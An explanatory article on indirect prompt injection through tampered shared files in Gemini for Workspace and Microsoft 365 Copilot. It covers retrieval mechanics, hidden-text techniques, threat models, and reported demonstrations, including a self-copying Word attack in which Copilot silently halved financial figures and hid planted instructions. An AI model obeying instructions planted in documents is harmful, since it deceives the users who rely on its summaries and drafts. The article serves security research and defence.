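# Tampering with shared documents to manipulate AI assistants in office software

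## How an office assistant reads shared files

Gemini in Google Workspace and Copilot in Microsoft 365 are AI assistants that use a language model to answer questions, summarise files or draft documents. They work from the user's files, many of which colleagues, clients or strangers can also edit. An attacker who writes or edits one of these files can change what the assistant tells the user without touching the model, its settings or the user's account.

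The model behind an office assistant receives company facts, such as last quarter's sales figures, afresh with each request rather than learning them in training. They arrive in its context, which is all the text the model gets for one answer: the vendor's instructions, the user's request and any file content. In a step called retrieval, the software searches the files the user can access and puts matching passages into the context. Engineers call the whole arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

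### One request, step by step

A sales director might ask an office assistant for a summary of the quarterly sales. *The life of a prompt*, by two Google product managers (Chilakapati and Camery, 2024), uses almost the same request to explain Gemini. The software looks for emails, earlier sales presentations and related documents that the user has permission to open, passes what it finds to the model, and returns the model's answer. Later documentation from both companies describes these stages in more detail.

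The software indexes the files before a user types anything. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes the general method, in which the software splits each document into blocks and converts every block into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. Microsoft lists Word, PowerPoint, PDF and OneNote files and web pages among the types its index covers. New files on a shared site in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-storage service, are added to the index daily, whereas changes to an indexed file are added immediately. An edit to an indexed report can therefore become searchable sooner than a new file.

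When the request arrives, the software turns it into one or more searches. Google's *Workspace Intelligence*, an undated white paper on the system that supplies Gemini with context, describes a layer that interprets the request, plans searches across several applications and starts further searches if the first ones return too little. The software then compares the request with the stored passages. Microsoft lets outside developers query the index behind Copilot, and the relevance score they get back is the cosine similarity between the request and the passage, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For a request with embedding *q* and a passage with embedding *d*:

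cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The similarity score is highest when the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Matching by meaning finds files that a keyword search would miss. In Google's example, a search for "Q3 revenue projections" finds a document titled "Fall Financial Estimates". Other signals also affect the ranking, such as whether the user was reading a particular file a few minutes earlier. But because similarity measures closeness of topic, a forged sales report with the same headings and regions as the genuine one can score just as well.

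The software also checks permissions. Google states that Gemini retrieves only material the user already has permission to open, and that it cannot retrieve a file the user could not find by an ordinary search. Help Net Security's *Google’s Workspace Intelligence promises privacy while running on your data* (April 2026) reports the same rule, and Microsoft gives an equivalent one for Copilot. The rule protects confidentiality by limiting retrieval to what the director may read. It does not take into account who else can edit a file, so a file that forty colleagues can edit passes the check as easily as one that only the director can edit.

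Next the software assembles the context. It cannot include everything, because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and because more text slows the answer. Google describes a component that scores, sanitises and compresses the results to fit. Google's help pages warn that Gemini may base its response on only part of the content when there are too many sources or very long ones. The resulting prompt is longer than the one the director typed. Microsoft calls it the grounded prompt and notes that it can contain text from "input files or other content Copilot discovers".

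Finally, the model writes its summary and the software adds citations. In Google Drive, a small number at the end of a sentence opens the cited file, according to Google's *Use Gemini in Drive for research & analysis*. These citations are useful but are not a reliable record of provenance, meaning which file and author a piece of text came from. Google acknowledges that Gemini may omit a source it used, cite a document it did not use for that point, or make up a source.

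### Three ways into the context

Search is one way a file reaches the model, but the simplest is for the user to have the file open. According to Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365*, Copilot in Word works with the document on the screen, while in the separate chat application it almost always searches across the organisation's data. The assistant may process an open file without being asked. Visser (2024), in *Automatically summarize Word documents with Copilot*, announced a feature that places a summary at the top of a Word document soon after the user opens it.

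The second route is attachment, in which a user links or adds a file for the assistant to rely on. In Google's applications, an added source stays active for the whole conversation, and Gemini can go back to sources from earlier turns. Google advises users to start a new conversation if they want to exclude a source. A tampered document, meaning a file that an attacker has written or edited to change an assistant's output, could therefore affect the answers to later questions as well as the one for which the user attached it.

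In the third case, the software finds the file without being asked, as in the sales example. The user may never have opened the file or known that it existed. Both vendors turn this kind of search on by default in common settings. For users with the relevant Copilot licence, Microsoft provides a Work IQ button that is initially on and lets Copilot consult their emails, files, chats and meetings. According to Google, Gemini searches Drive, Gmail, Chat and Calendar when a user starts a conversation from scratch, although web search is initially off.

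Administrators can narrow the third route more easily than the other two. According to Google's privacy documentation of October 2026, an administrator can stop Gemini from searching Drive, but users can still ask about a file they have open or link in a request. The same documentation states that, by default, Gemini does not draw on the organisation's Drive or Gmail while a user has a file open that outsiders can also open or that came from outside the organisation. Google says this restriction is meant to keep internal information out of documents that outsiders can see. Gemini can still read the open file, including anything an outsider wrote in it.

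### Instructions and file content in one stream

The model receives the passages, the vendor's instructions and the user's request as a single sequence of text, with no separate channel for commands. Developers can mark where the vendor's instructions end and a file begins, and can train the model to give the two parts different weight, but the model still processes both in the same way and bases its answer on all of the text. An imperative sentence in a sales report has the same form as one from the user.

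In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) calls this the "commingling of trusted and untrusted data" and contrasts it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form field, such as the one for a name. Developers have precise guidance for preventing SQL injection. They can send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. Rehberger found no equally deterministic fix for language models.

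Forbidding the model to act on anything written in a file would prevent planted instructions from working, but it would also rule out much of what people use the assistant for. Users may want it to follow a template or apply the steps in a how-to guide to a spreadsheet. Comments in a draft are often requests from colleagues ("shorten this paragraph", "add the March figures"), and in April 2026 Microsoft suggested that users ask Copilot in Word to go through all unresolved comments and tracked changes and write a review summary. Microsoft (2026) scheduled general release of the underlying features for early June. A narrower rule would let the model follow text in a file only where the user has asked it to. This is closer to what users want, but the model must then judge how far the request extends. A user who asks for help with the comments in a report presumably wants a paragraph shortened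 but does not want a rival department's figures removed, though comments may request both.

Attackers were exploiting the mixture of instructions and data before assistants began reading office files. By Rehberger's account, the security company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison later named it prompt injection. The early cases were direct prompt injection, in which the attacker typed text that overrode the developer's instructions. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the victim asks the assistant an ordinary question and the attacker's instructions are in the content it reads to answer.

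Greshake and colleagues tested the idea on applications they had built around OpenAI's models and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time. They planted text that made Bing Chat summarise search results wrongly and slant its answers towards a political side. Bing Chat also refused some prompts when a user typed them but complied when the same kind of prompt appeared in a web page. In most cases the effect lasted through the rest of the conversation. These were individual demonstrations on 2023 systems, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed against any current product. The researchers also anticipated attacks on office assistants, warning that the same technique could hide particular documents from an assistant or falsify summaries of files that people use for medical, financial or legal decisions.

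Google now warns in its help pages that attackers may share malicious content with a user who then unintentionally refers to it in a request to Gemini.

### Text that a reader may overlook

A careful reader might spot a strange sentence in a report, but this is less likely when the model receives text that the reader does not notice. The software that prepares a file for a language model extracts its characters and usually drops their colour and size. White words on a white page, or words in one-point type, can then reach the model as ordinary text. Greshake and colleagues hid instructions in web pages as HTML comments, which browsers do not display, and the version of Bing Chat in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser followed them. Rehberger describes Unicode characters that do not appear on screen at all but that language models can interpret.

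Other text is visible to anyone who looks for it but is easy to miss. Comments and tracked changes appear in the margin, where a reader in a hurry may have hidden them, and Microsoft lists summarizing comments and discussions among the features of Copilot in Word. A presentation's audience doesn't see the speaker notes beneath the slides, and whether an assistant such as Gemini in Slides receives them depends on what its maker's software extracts. Text can also go unnoticed in a long file, because people ask for summaries of such files when they don't intend to read them. Microsoft allows summaries of Word documents of up to 3,000 pages, and its *Summarize your presentation with Copilot in PowerPoint* gives a limit of about 40,000 words.

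Hiding text in a picture may not always work. The index that Microsoft opens to developers does not return images or charts, so an assistant would not receive the picture's text through that index, though it might receive it another way.

### Planted instructions, false content and two conditions

Not every tampered document contains a command. A planted instruction is text that tells the model what to do. False content consists of untrue statements or figures, with no instruction to the model. The difference shows in two versions of a sales report, with figures adapted from a fictional company in RoyChowdhury and colleagues. The first contains a planted instruction, described here by its function:

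> North region, fourth quarter: $11.1 million.
> [A line directing any AI assistant to leave all other sales reports out of its summary.]

The second contains only false content:

> North region, fourth quarter: $1.1 million.
> Sales fell by 65 per cent from the third quarter.

A filter that scans for commands can detect an instruction planted in a shared file. A file with false figures and no instruction reads like any other report, and only someone with access to the true figures could tell that it is wrong. Attackers can also combine the two methods, using false figures to supply the wrong answer and an instruction to stop the assistant from giving the right one.

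RoyChowdhury and colleagues use their fictional company to argue that false content alone is not enough for an attack to succeed. An employee, Eve, writes a forged report that contradicts the genuine one by her manager, Alice. When the sales director asks Copilot about sales, it presents both reports with a link to each, which gives the director reason to be suspicious. The researchers count this as a failed attack. But if the search had returned only Eve's file, the director would have seen no contradiction. Conflicting files are also an everyday problem without any attack. Microsoft warns that Copilot can give outdated answers from an earlier version of a file and advises users to point it to the right one when several similar files exist.

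Any attack of this kind must meet two conditions. The tampered text must reach the context, and the model must then follow it, if it is an instruction, or believe it, in the plain sense of repeating it or relying on it as fact. Researchers measure the first with the exposure rate, the share of test runs in which the model reads the planted text. The attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the attacker achieves the goal. When the text can work only by being read, the two are related as follows:

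attack success rate = exposure rate × share of exposed runs in which the attack succeeds

If, for example, the model reads the planted text in 40 per cent of runs and the attack succeeds in half of those, the attack success rate is 20 per cent. A model that reads the text every time but usually ignores it could have the same rate. Better ranking or tighter sharing would help in the first case but do little in the second.

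Whether planted text reaches the model depends largely on how the assistant gets the file. If the victim has the file open or attaches it, the model will usually see the text unless the file is too long for the context window. If the assistant finds the file through search, the attacker must write a passage that outranks competing passages for a question the attacker can only guess at. Experimenters who paste the tampered text straight into the context skip this step and measure only how the model responds to the text. Greshake and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers. Their planted text worked in small examples but was much less effective inside larger applications. Because the rules for choosing what enters the context were proprietary, they called for more research before judging whether the attack was feasible in practice.

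## What an attacker needs: access to a file or access to the model

Planting text in a file takes far less access than changing the model that reads it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on generative AI by what the attacker controls: some of the training data, the model itself, the queries sent to it, or the resources it reads while running, such as documents and web pages. Someone who tampers with a shared document needs only the last kind of control, and one file may be enough.

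RoyChowdhury and colleagues set their version of the attack in a company whose employees trust Copilot but cannot trust all their coworkers. The attacker is an employee whose only action is to store a document on the company's drive. The researchers exclude attackers who manipulate the prompt directly, corrupt the training data, gain extra privileges or break into the operating system.

### Three routes into a victim's files

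An attacker needs edit permission to change a file that the victim already uses, and many colleagues have that permission for a budget or a project plan. Permission to comment could be enough if the assistant also reads comments. The new text inherits the file's title, location and owner, which the victim has reason to trust. But the attacker does not see the victim's question or know which passages the software will select to answer it. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents working in simulated offices, compensated for this by giving the editing attacker the victim's complete request and a record of an earlier run. Even so, edited files worked less well as attacks than new ones in a small comparison.

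To add a file to a shared folder, an attacker needs permission to create files there, and the victim must be able to read them. According to RoyChowdhury and colleagues, the attacker needs no permission on the victim's other documents. The new file has to compete with those documents, so the attacker needs some idea of what the victim will ask. Yang and colleagues assume that an insider learns three or four keywords from the request, such as a company's name and the type of analysis, through ordinary workplace conversation. The attacker can then use those words in the filename. The attacker cannot access the full request, files outside their own permissions, or the victim's logged-in email and calendar.

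An outsider can create a file in a personal account and share it with the victim without permission from anyone in the victim's organisation, if its settings let staff receive files from outside. *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation* (Martin and Yeung, 2024), a report for the security company HiddenLayer, describes sharing a document between two Google accounts. The document had no effect on Gemini's answer when its title was unrelated to the question, but Gemini used it once the title matched the question's subject. An outsider usually has to guess such titles without seeing the victim's folders or knowing the terms colleagues use.

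Organisations also bring in outsiders' files themselves. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. If the recruiter saves that CV in a shared folder, the applicant's text sits beside internal documents even though the applicant did not put it there.

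Insiders have an advantage because they can rehearse on the company's own system. An employee with the same assistant as the victim can ask it the likely question and see whether a forged report comes up, though the ranking may differ for another user. Outsiders can practise on their own accounts, as Martin and Yeung did, but not on the victim's files. Neither insiders nor outsiders normally see the answer the victim gets. RoyChowdhury and colleagues argued in 2024 that software vendors had concentrated on outside threats and neglected insiders, citing Microsoft's emphasis on protecting company data from vendors, governments and other outsiders.

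### Comparison with attacks on the model or the account

The table compares a tampered document with four other ways of manipulating an assistant's output.

| | Tampered document | Direct prompt injection | Training-data poisoning | Changed weights or vendor instructions | Account takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | Permission to edit, add or share one file | Use of the assistant | Control of some training data | Control of the model or the vendor's systems | The victim's password or an open session |
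| **Moment of effect** | When an assistant reads the file | During the attacker's conversation | After training on the corrupted data | When the changed version enters service | As soon as the attacker gets in |
| **Who is harmed** | Anyone whose assistant reads the file | Usually nobody outside that conversation | Users of the model, sometimes only those who use a trigger word | Users of the changed version | The account's owner and people who trust its messages |
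| **How long it lasts** | Until someone removes the text and stored copies expire | Usually one conversation | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Until the operator restores a clean version | Until the owner or an administrator regains control |
| **Trace** | The file, its owner and perhaps a citation | The conversation log | Corrupted samples in a very large dataset | Altered weights or a record of the change | Sign-in records and actions in the victim's name |
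| **Who can repair it** | The file's owner or an administrator | The vendor | The model's developer | The vendor or model supplier | The user or an administrator |

NIST defines a direct prompting attack as one in which the attacker is the system's primary user. RoyChowdhury and colleagues note that the person who writes a prompt is usually the one who sees the response. If Eve typed an instruction that made Copilot report a collapse in sales, she would normally be the only person to read the result. In their FAQ, RoyChowdhury and colleagues explain that an insider cannot change someone else's prompt and so has to use retrieval to influence that person's answer.

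A file, by contrast, reaches everyone whose assistant reads it, and the attacker writes it only once. If ten colleagues each ask about sales and the attack succeeds 20 per cent of the time, on average two of them will get a manipulated answer. If the ten runs were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. They probably would not be fully independent, because the same model would be reading the same text and answering similar questions, so the attack might work on most of the colleagues or on none.

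Direct injection can still harm other people. NIST notes that when a model works as an agent, its user can type instructions that misuse its tools, for example to run database commands. Greshake and colleagues describe attackers who trick a victim into pasting prepared text into a chatbot. A manipulated answer can also spread if its reader saves it in a document that other people's assistants later retrieve.

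Training-data poisoning can reach far more people than tampering with a file, but the attacker has to wait for a developer to train on the corrupted data. NIST describes attackers buying web domains that appear in a dataset's list of addresses and replacing their content. A model trained on this data can summarise text wrongly whenever a request contains a certain word, and corrupting a relatively small share of the dataset may be enough. Poisoning is a poor way to change one company's fourth-quarter figures, because an office assistant takes those from files when it handles the request. Even a model trained on a false figure would normally receive the genuine report in its context.

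An attacker can change a model's weights directly only if the weights are openly available or a service lets customers train the model further. Customers of Google Workspace or Microsoft 365 ordinarily cannot alter the assistant's shared model or the vendor's instructions to it. NIST also describes attackers offering a maliciously built model for other developers to adopt, and cites research in which hidden behaviour survived later safety training.

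The owner of a tampered file can delete the malicious lines without the vendor's help. This removes one attack but leaves the assistant just as vulnerable to the next. Repairing a poisoned model is much harder. According to NIST, finding the corrupted samples in a large body of training data may be very difficult, and exactly removing the influence of particular records requires retraining the model from scratch or from a saved earlier version.

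RoyChowdhury and colleagues consider their attack easier to mount and harder to trace than poisoning. The access it needs does make it easier to mount, but whether it is harder to trace depends on what else the attacker does. In their simplest successful attack, Copilot still linked to Eve's file and named her. Tracing became difficult when the planted text also told the assistant to omit the citation, or when Eve deleted the file and left a dead link.

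Taking over the victim's account would give an attacker access to the victim's files, mail and assistant, but putting wrong figures in a summary doesn't require that much access. A takeover also has an obvious remedy, since changing the password and ending open sessions can lock the attacker out, but neither step removes a tampered document from a shared folder.

### The confused deputy

RoyChowdhury and colleagues took the name ConfusedPilot from the confused deputy, a program that has more authority than an attacker, who tricks it into using that authority for them. The idea comes from Hardy (1988). *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded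 which language features people used in a statistics file in SYSX. So that it could update this file, Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write files anywhere in SYSX.

The billing records were also in a file in SYSX. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The user had no authority to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

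Hardy thought the fundamental problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. He did not blame the code that wrote the output, which had been correct until the company added the licence. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two sources of authority, but some of its applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, each of which identifies a file and authorises the program to write to it. The user would have to supply a capability for the output file, so knowing the name of the billing file would no longer be enough.

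An assistant that leaks confidential files fits this pattern closely. Suppose the sales director can open salary records and Eve cannot. If a line in Eve's report makes the director's assistant copy those records into a folder Eve can read, the assistant has used the director's authority for Eve's benefit. Yang and colleagues chose goals for their benchmark that require information or privileges the victim's agent has and the attacker lacks. Passing work between agents can make the problem worse, which *DelegateGuard* (2026) attributes to subtasks that inherit more authority than they need and keep it for too long.

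*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined three toolkits for building agents. All three limited which tools an agent could use, but by default none checked whether a specific call, with its amount or destination, was allowed. In a simulation, LangChain, one of the toolkits, changed a payout account to one chosen by the attacker. A separate check against a list of approved accounts, which the model could not alter, blocked the same call. The simulation used a fixed call in place of a compromised model's output, so it tested the software around the model and not the model's own resistance. Mellafe Zuvic also states that the check does not constrain text returned to a user.

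An altered summary is that kind of text. Eve is allowed to write her report, the director is allowed to read it, and the director asked for a summary of such reports. If the summary repeats her false figures, the assistant has given them credibility without opening a file or taking an action that was forbidden to her. The director might question a report that contradicts the regional manager's, but be less wary of the same numbers in the assistant's answer. Greshake and colleagues warned that a confident tone and citations could lead users to rely too much on such answers. RoyChowdhury and colleagues add that when a citation is missing, readers may assume the claim comes from the model's own knowledge. They count both the model and the person reading the answer as victims. By contrast, the billing records in Hardy's story disappeared without anyone having to believe the compiler.

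Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a stricter test of the difference. They call an agent's action secure if four conditions hold:

- the user authorised the objective
- the action serves that objective
- the instructions come from authenticated sources
- the flow of information respects permissions.

A summary of a file that contains false figures but no planted instruction appears to meet all four. The assistant does what the user asked, using a file it is allowed to read, but the answer is wrong.

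The analogy works somewhat better if Eve's report also contains a planted instruction to ignore other sources. She has no right to delete the regional manager's report, but she can keep it out of the director's summary, which has much the same effect if the director reads only the summary. In a sense, Eve has borrowed the assistant's authority to select sources. This authority is more limited than the compiler's licence, because the genuine report remains intact and the director can still open it. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, applies Hardy's term more narrowly, to agents whose access to tools turns incorrect text into incorrect actions.

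The limits of the analogy affect which remedies can work. David C argues that developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it does not separate data from instructions. He favours limiting the damage and quotes a proposal that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. This rule would stop the assistant from opening salary records on Eve's behalf when it processes her report. Her false sales figures could still appear in the summary, since she needs no special privilege to write them.

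### Limits on the attacker

An attacker with permission to write a file still has to get the assistant to read it. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent becomes less likely to encounter a planted prompt as the number of files grows. Their simulated offices contain between 115 and 328 files per task, and a large company could have far more. The attacker also has little control over timing. The victim may ask the relevant question before a new file enters the index, or never ask it.

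The victim must also have permission to read the file, so the attacker must choose how widely to share it. A report shared only with the director can affect only the director's assistant. Sharing it with the whole department could affect many more answers, but people who know the true figures could then read it too. In the example from RoyChowdhury and colleagues, Alice, who wrote the genuine report, has access to Eve's forgery.

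The attacker may also be identifiable, because Google Docs and Word files stored in SharePoint keep version histories that can show which account made an edit. The owner can also use the history to restore the earlier text. Being identified should worry an employee more than an outsider who opened an account for the purpose, and if a link allows anyone to edit without signing in, the history may not identify the editor. The history helps only if someone suspects the right file. If Eve changed the figures in Alice's report instead of writing her own, the assistant's citation would lead to a document owned by Alice, and the director would have to open its history to find Eve's edit.

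## Demonstrations in Google Slides, Google Drive and Microsoft Word

In September 2024, Martin and Yeung used tampered documents to replace Gemini's summaries of files in Google Slides and Google Drive. In *Context Collapse, Part 3* (July 2026), the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy described how instructions planted in a document had made Copilot alter a Word report and copy the same instructions into it. Both are proofs of concept, built to show that an attack is possible.

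### A poem in place of a summary

Martin and Yeung first asked Gemini to create a presentation about its own features. Then, in the speaker notes under each slide, they instructed Gemini to answer any request for a summary with a five-line poem and to leave the notes out of its list of sources. The first words of the poem's lines were to spell out the title of a 1980s pop song. At the time, Gemini in Slides began to summarise a presentation as soon as someone opened it. When the researchers opened the Gemini sidebar, they found the poem instead of a summary.

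Gemini in Slides therefore received speaker notes, which a colleague checking the slides could easily skip. The researchers add that tiny, invisible text on the slides themselves would also work. SecurityWeek's *Security Firm Shows How Threat Actors Could Abuse Google's Gemini AI Assistant* describes the attack as starting when someone asks for a summary, but in this case nobody had to ask. The attacker didn't have to guess the victim's question, because the request in Slides was always for a summary of the open file, and Gemini always read the file with the planted text.

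Martin and Yeung chose the poem because it was harmless, but a user who sees a poem in place of a summary knows that something has gone wrong. They had already produced a more believable result in Gmail, using an email with instructions in white text that applied only if the user asked about a holiday itinerary. When they asked that question, Gemini displayed a warning that the user's password had been compromised and gave the address of a fake page for changing it. The same method could presumably have put a plausible false summary into Slides, though the researchers do not report trying it. Google told them that it considered the behaviour intended.

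### One file changes the summary of another

While working on Slides, Martin and Yeung noticed that the planted text occasionally affected the Gemini sidebar in Google Drive as well. To investigate, they put two documents in a Drive account. One was a rant about bananas, and the other, titled "Chopin", contained a modified version of the instructions from the Slides test. When they asked Gemini to summarise the banana document, it returned the output specified in the Chopin document.

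In Slides, the planted text changed the summary of the file that contained it. In Drive, it changed the summary of a file that the attacker had not touched, so anyone who checked the banana document for the cause would have found nothing wrong there. An attacker would therefore not need permission to edit the target, only a way to put another file where the assistant's search could find it. Restricting who can edit an important report protects the report's text but not the assistant's summary of it.

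The researchers then repeated the test across two accounts. They shared the Chopin document with an account that had no file about bananas, and again asked Gemini for a summary of the banana document. Gemini replied that there was no such document, but below the reply it suggested summarising the Chopin document, which showed that its search covered files shared by other people. Martin and Yeung then created a banana document and gave the file with the planted instructions a title that mentioned bananas. This time Gemini followed the instructions.

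The new title probably helped, but the test does not isolate its effect because the researchers both renamed the file and added a banana document. The attack had also worked under the unrelated title in the single-account test, possibly because the account held so few documents that a search returned most of them whatever their titles. Martin and Yeung do not say how many other files their accounts contained. In an employee's Drive with thousands of files, Gemini might never have retrieved the Chopin document.

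These results apply to Gemini as of September 2024. Google's current documentation describes two safeguards that could make similar attacks harder, which are sanitising search results and, by default, limiting searches while a user has an outsider's file open. The limit would not have prevented the Slides attack, because the planted text was in the open file itself. The documentation also does not show how Gemini would now respond to the 2024 tests.

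Later evidence on Gemini concerns its memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covers an analysis by the security company Forcepoint of memory poisoning, in which an assistant stores an attacker's false statement and uses it in later, unrelated conversations. According to TechRadar, researchers have demonstrated this on Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The article also cites MINJA, an academic experiment on three models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash. More than 95 per cent of attempts to plant a false record succeeded, and over 70 per cent of the attacks achieved their goal. A January 2026 paper criticised the experiment's conditions as idealised. The experiment shows that stored text could mislead one of Google's models, but the attackers typed ordinary queries rather than tampering with documents, and they did not test Slides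 or Drive.

### Halved figures in a Word report

The Word attack is the third part of Måløy's series on how outside text influences Copilot. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* summarises the first two. In June 2026, Måløy showed that a malicious web page could make Copilot's summary feature save an unwanted memory, which persisted across the victim's web and work sessions until someone deleted it by hand. In the second part, hidden instructions in emails from outside an organisation made Copilot in Outlook give the wrong times in a summary of the day's calendar and insert internal material into replies to the attacker. In a third variant, the email contained a fake result from a software tool, and Copilot reported that the organisation was under cyberattack.

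Microsoft fixed the memory problem for every customer without asking them to do anything. Its Outlook fix works only if an organisation has turned on a setting that flags external senders.

Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) explains that an attacker has to succeed within a single prompt when an assistant has no memory, but can spread the attack over time when it does. The effects then appear in a context where defences are often lower. An ordinary Word file can act as this kind of memory, because it keeps whatever text Copilot writes into it until somebody uses the file again.

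The Hacker News gives the fullest account of the Word test, in which Copilot drafted a quarterly financial report from several source files, including a market analysis that contained planted instructions. *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the instructions were in white eight-point text. Word removes colour and font size before it passes text to the model, so Copilot could still read them.

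The planted text instructed Copilot to change the report it was drafting, and to copy the full instructions into the report and hide them. It presented the copying and hiding as a requirement for tracking sources and keeping the report readable. Copilot halved every financial figure and added the planted text to the new file in white eight-point type, without telling the user about either change.

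Copilot had the right numbers in its context and changed them as it wrote, so the market analysis did not need to contain any false figures. Giving Copilot accurate sources did not protect the user here, though it might protect against a forged sales report.

Halving the figures also leaves a report largely consistent with itself. Regional sales still add up to the total, and the profit margin stays the same if revenue and profit are both halved. A reader who checked the draft's arithmetic would find no mistake, and could discover the change only by comparing the draft with its sources or already knowing roughly what the figures should be.

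### How Copilot came to use the file

According to The Hacker News, the tampered document can enter the model's context when the user attaches it or when Copilot's Work IQ feature selects it from OneDrive, Microsoft's storage service for a user's own files. Word can base a draft on up to 20 files, emails or meetings.

In the test, Copilot searched OneDrive, found the market analysis outside the folder that held the other sources, and included it in the draft. Even a user who had carefully checked that folder would have missed the file. The attack still depended on Work IQ selecting the file as relevant. A market analysis is a natural source for a financial report, but Work IQ might not have selected a file on an unrelated subject.

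Måløy gives an example of how such a file could get into a company. An attacker breaks into a website that the company trusts and alters a market analysis there. The attacker doesn't need an account at the company or to share anything with an employee. An employee unknowingly downloads the altered analysis and uses it as source material for a report, and Copilot alters the company's internal figures.

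The attack still requires someone to ask Copilot to draft or edit a document, which Copilot's users do routinely. As The Hacker News points out, it is therefore not zero-click (needing no action from the victim).

### Planted text that copies itself

In a second session, Måløy left out the market analysis and attached only the first-quarter report that Copilot had produced. Copilot then drafted a second-quarter report in which it halved the figures again and added the planted text, The Hacker News reports. The attack no longer depended on the attacker's document, because a file created inside the company now carried the same instructions.

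Copying can put an attacker's text in folders that the attacker has no permission to write to. An outsider cannot write to a finance department's private folder, but an employee in that department can, and so can Copilot when it works for that employee. If the employee saves an infected report there, the planted text is saved too. Employees who distrust documents from outside also have no obvious reason to distrust a report written by a colleague.

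It also makes the attack harder to undo. Deleting the market analysis doesn't fix the first-quarter report, and correcting that report doesn't fix the second-quarter one, so someone has to find and clean every affected document.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues noted that a wrong answer can also spread when someone saves it in a new document. In that case, the same false statement passes from file to file, whereas planted instructions that copy themselves can later change figures that did not exist when the attacker wrote the instructions, such as next quarter's revenue.

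Before the Word test, security researchers had already built a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, for AI assistants. Måløy cites this project, Morris II, which targeted email assistants. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* explains how it worked. The researchers wrote an email containing instructions, and the assistant stored it among the messages it could retrieve. When the assistant later retrieved the email to help write a reply, the instructions made it steal data from other emails, and the reply carried the instructions to the next recipient. In another version, the researchers encoded the instructions in an image that the assistant forwarded to further addresses.

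Måløy says that, to his knowledge, his is among the first public demonstrations of such copying between documents in a mainstream commercial office suite. Willison (2026) notes that hidden white text is already common, for instance in job applications, but says this was the first example he had seen that was designed to copy itself.

The comparison with a worm has limits. Conventional worms can often spread without anyone's help, whereas this one moves only when somebody uses an infected file in another Copilot draft or edit. How far it would spread depends on how often that happens and how often the copying works. If *m* is the average number of later drafts that use each infected file, and *p* is the share of those drafts into which Copilot copies the planted text, then each infected file produces on average

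*R* = *m* × *p*

new infected files. Suppose that Copilot copies the text half the time. If employees use each report in three later drafts, *R* is 1.5 and the number of infected files grows with each round. If they use each report only once, *R* is 0.5 and the attack tends to die out after about two files in all, including the first. The Word test shows that *p* is greater than zero. It does not give a value for *p* or *m*, and *m* would vary widely between a template that everyone uses and a memo that nobody reopens.

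### One figure through two drafts

This hypothetical example, with invented numbers, shows how a reader could lose track of where an error came from. A company's accounts record revenue of $8.0 million in the first quarter and $8.4 million in the second. An analyst asks Copilot to draft the first-quarter report, and Copilot uses both the accounts and a tampered market analysis. Three months later, a colleague asks for the second-quarter report and attaches the first-quarter report and the new accounts. In this example, Copilot halves every figure it handles, including those it takes from the earlier report.

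| Document | Material Copilot uses | First-quarter revenue shown | Apparent author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | None | $8.0 million | Finance department |
| First-quarter report | Accounts and tampered market analysis | $4.0 million | The analyst |
| Second-quarter report | First-quarter report and new accounts | $2.0 million | The colleague |

The second-quarter report gives the new quarter's revenue as $4.2 million. Beside a first-quarter figure of $2.0 million, this looks like growth of 110 per cent, which ought to make the colleague suspicious. The colleague looks up the first-quarter report, which was already wrong, finds $4.0 million and corrects the comparison. Growth now appears to be 5 per cent, which is the true rate, and the report looks sound, although both revenue figures are half what they should be.

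An investigator could trace the error in the second-quarter report to the first-quarter report, which the analyst created and whose version history may show only edits from the analyst's account. The colleague did not use the market analysis as a source, so the investigator would need to know which files Copilot had read three months earlier to connect it with the error. According to The Hacker News, Måløy argues that this makes the manipulation harder to trace.

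The hidden text remains as evidence. If an investigator finds it in one report, searching for the same words could identify other affected files, and their dates might show which came first. Telepolis.pl's *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie*, a Polish news report, describes a more direct remedy proposed by Måløy, in which each document that Copilot generates would carry a record of its sources and of the changes the model made. The record would help someone trace the planted text but would not stop it from spreading.

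### The 144 days before publication

Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, with videos, instructions for reproducing it and the exact planted text. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. He had planned to wait 90 days before publishing, but in June the company asked him to wait until 15 July. According to Telepolis.pl, he then offered to wait another two weeks. He published on 28 July, 144 days after his first report, and thanked Microsoft's staff for working with him.

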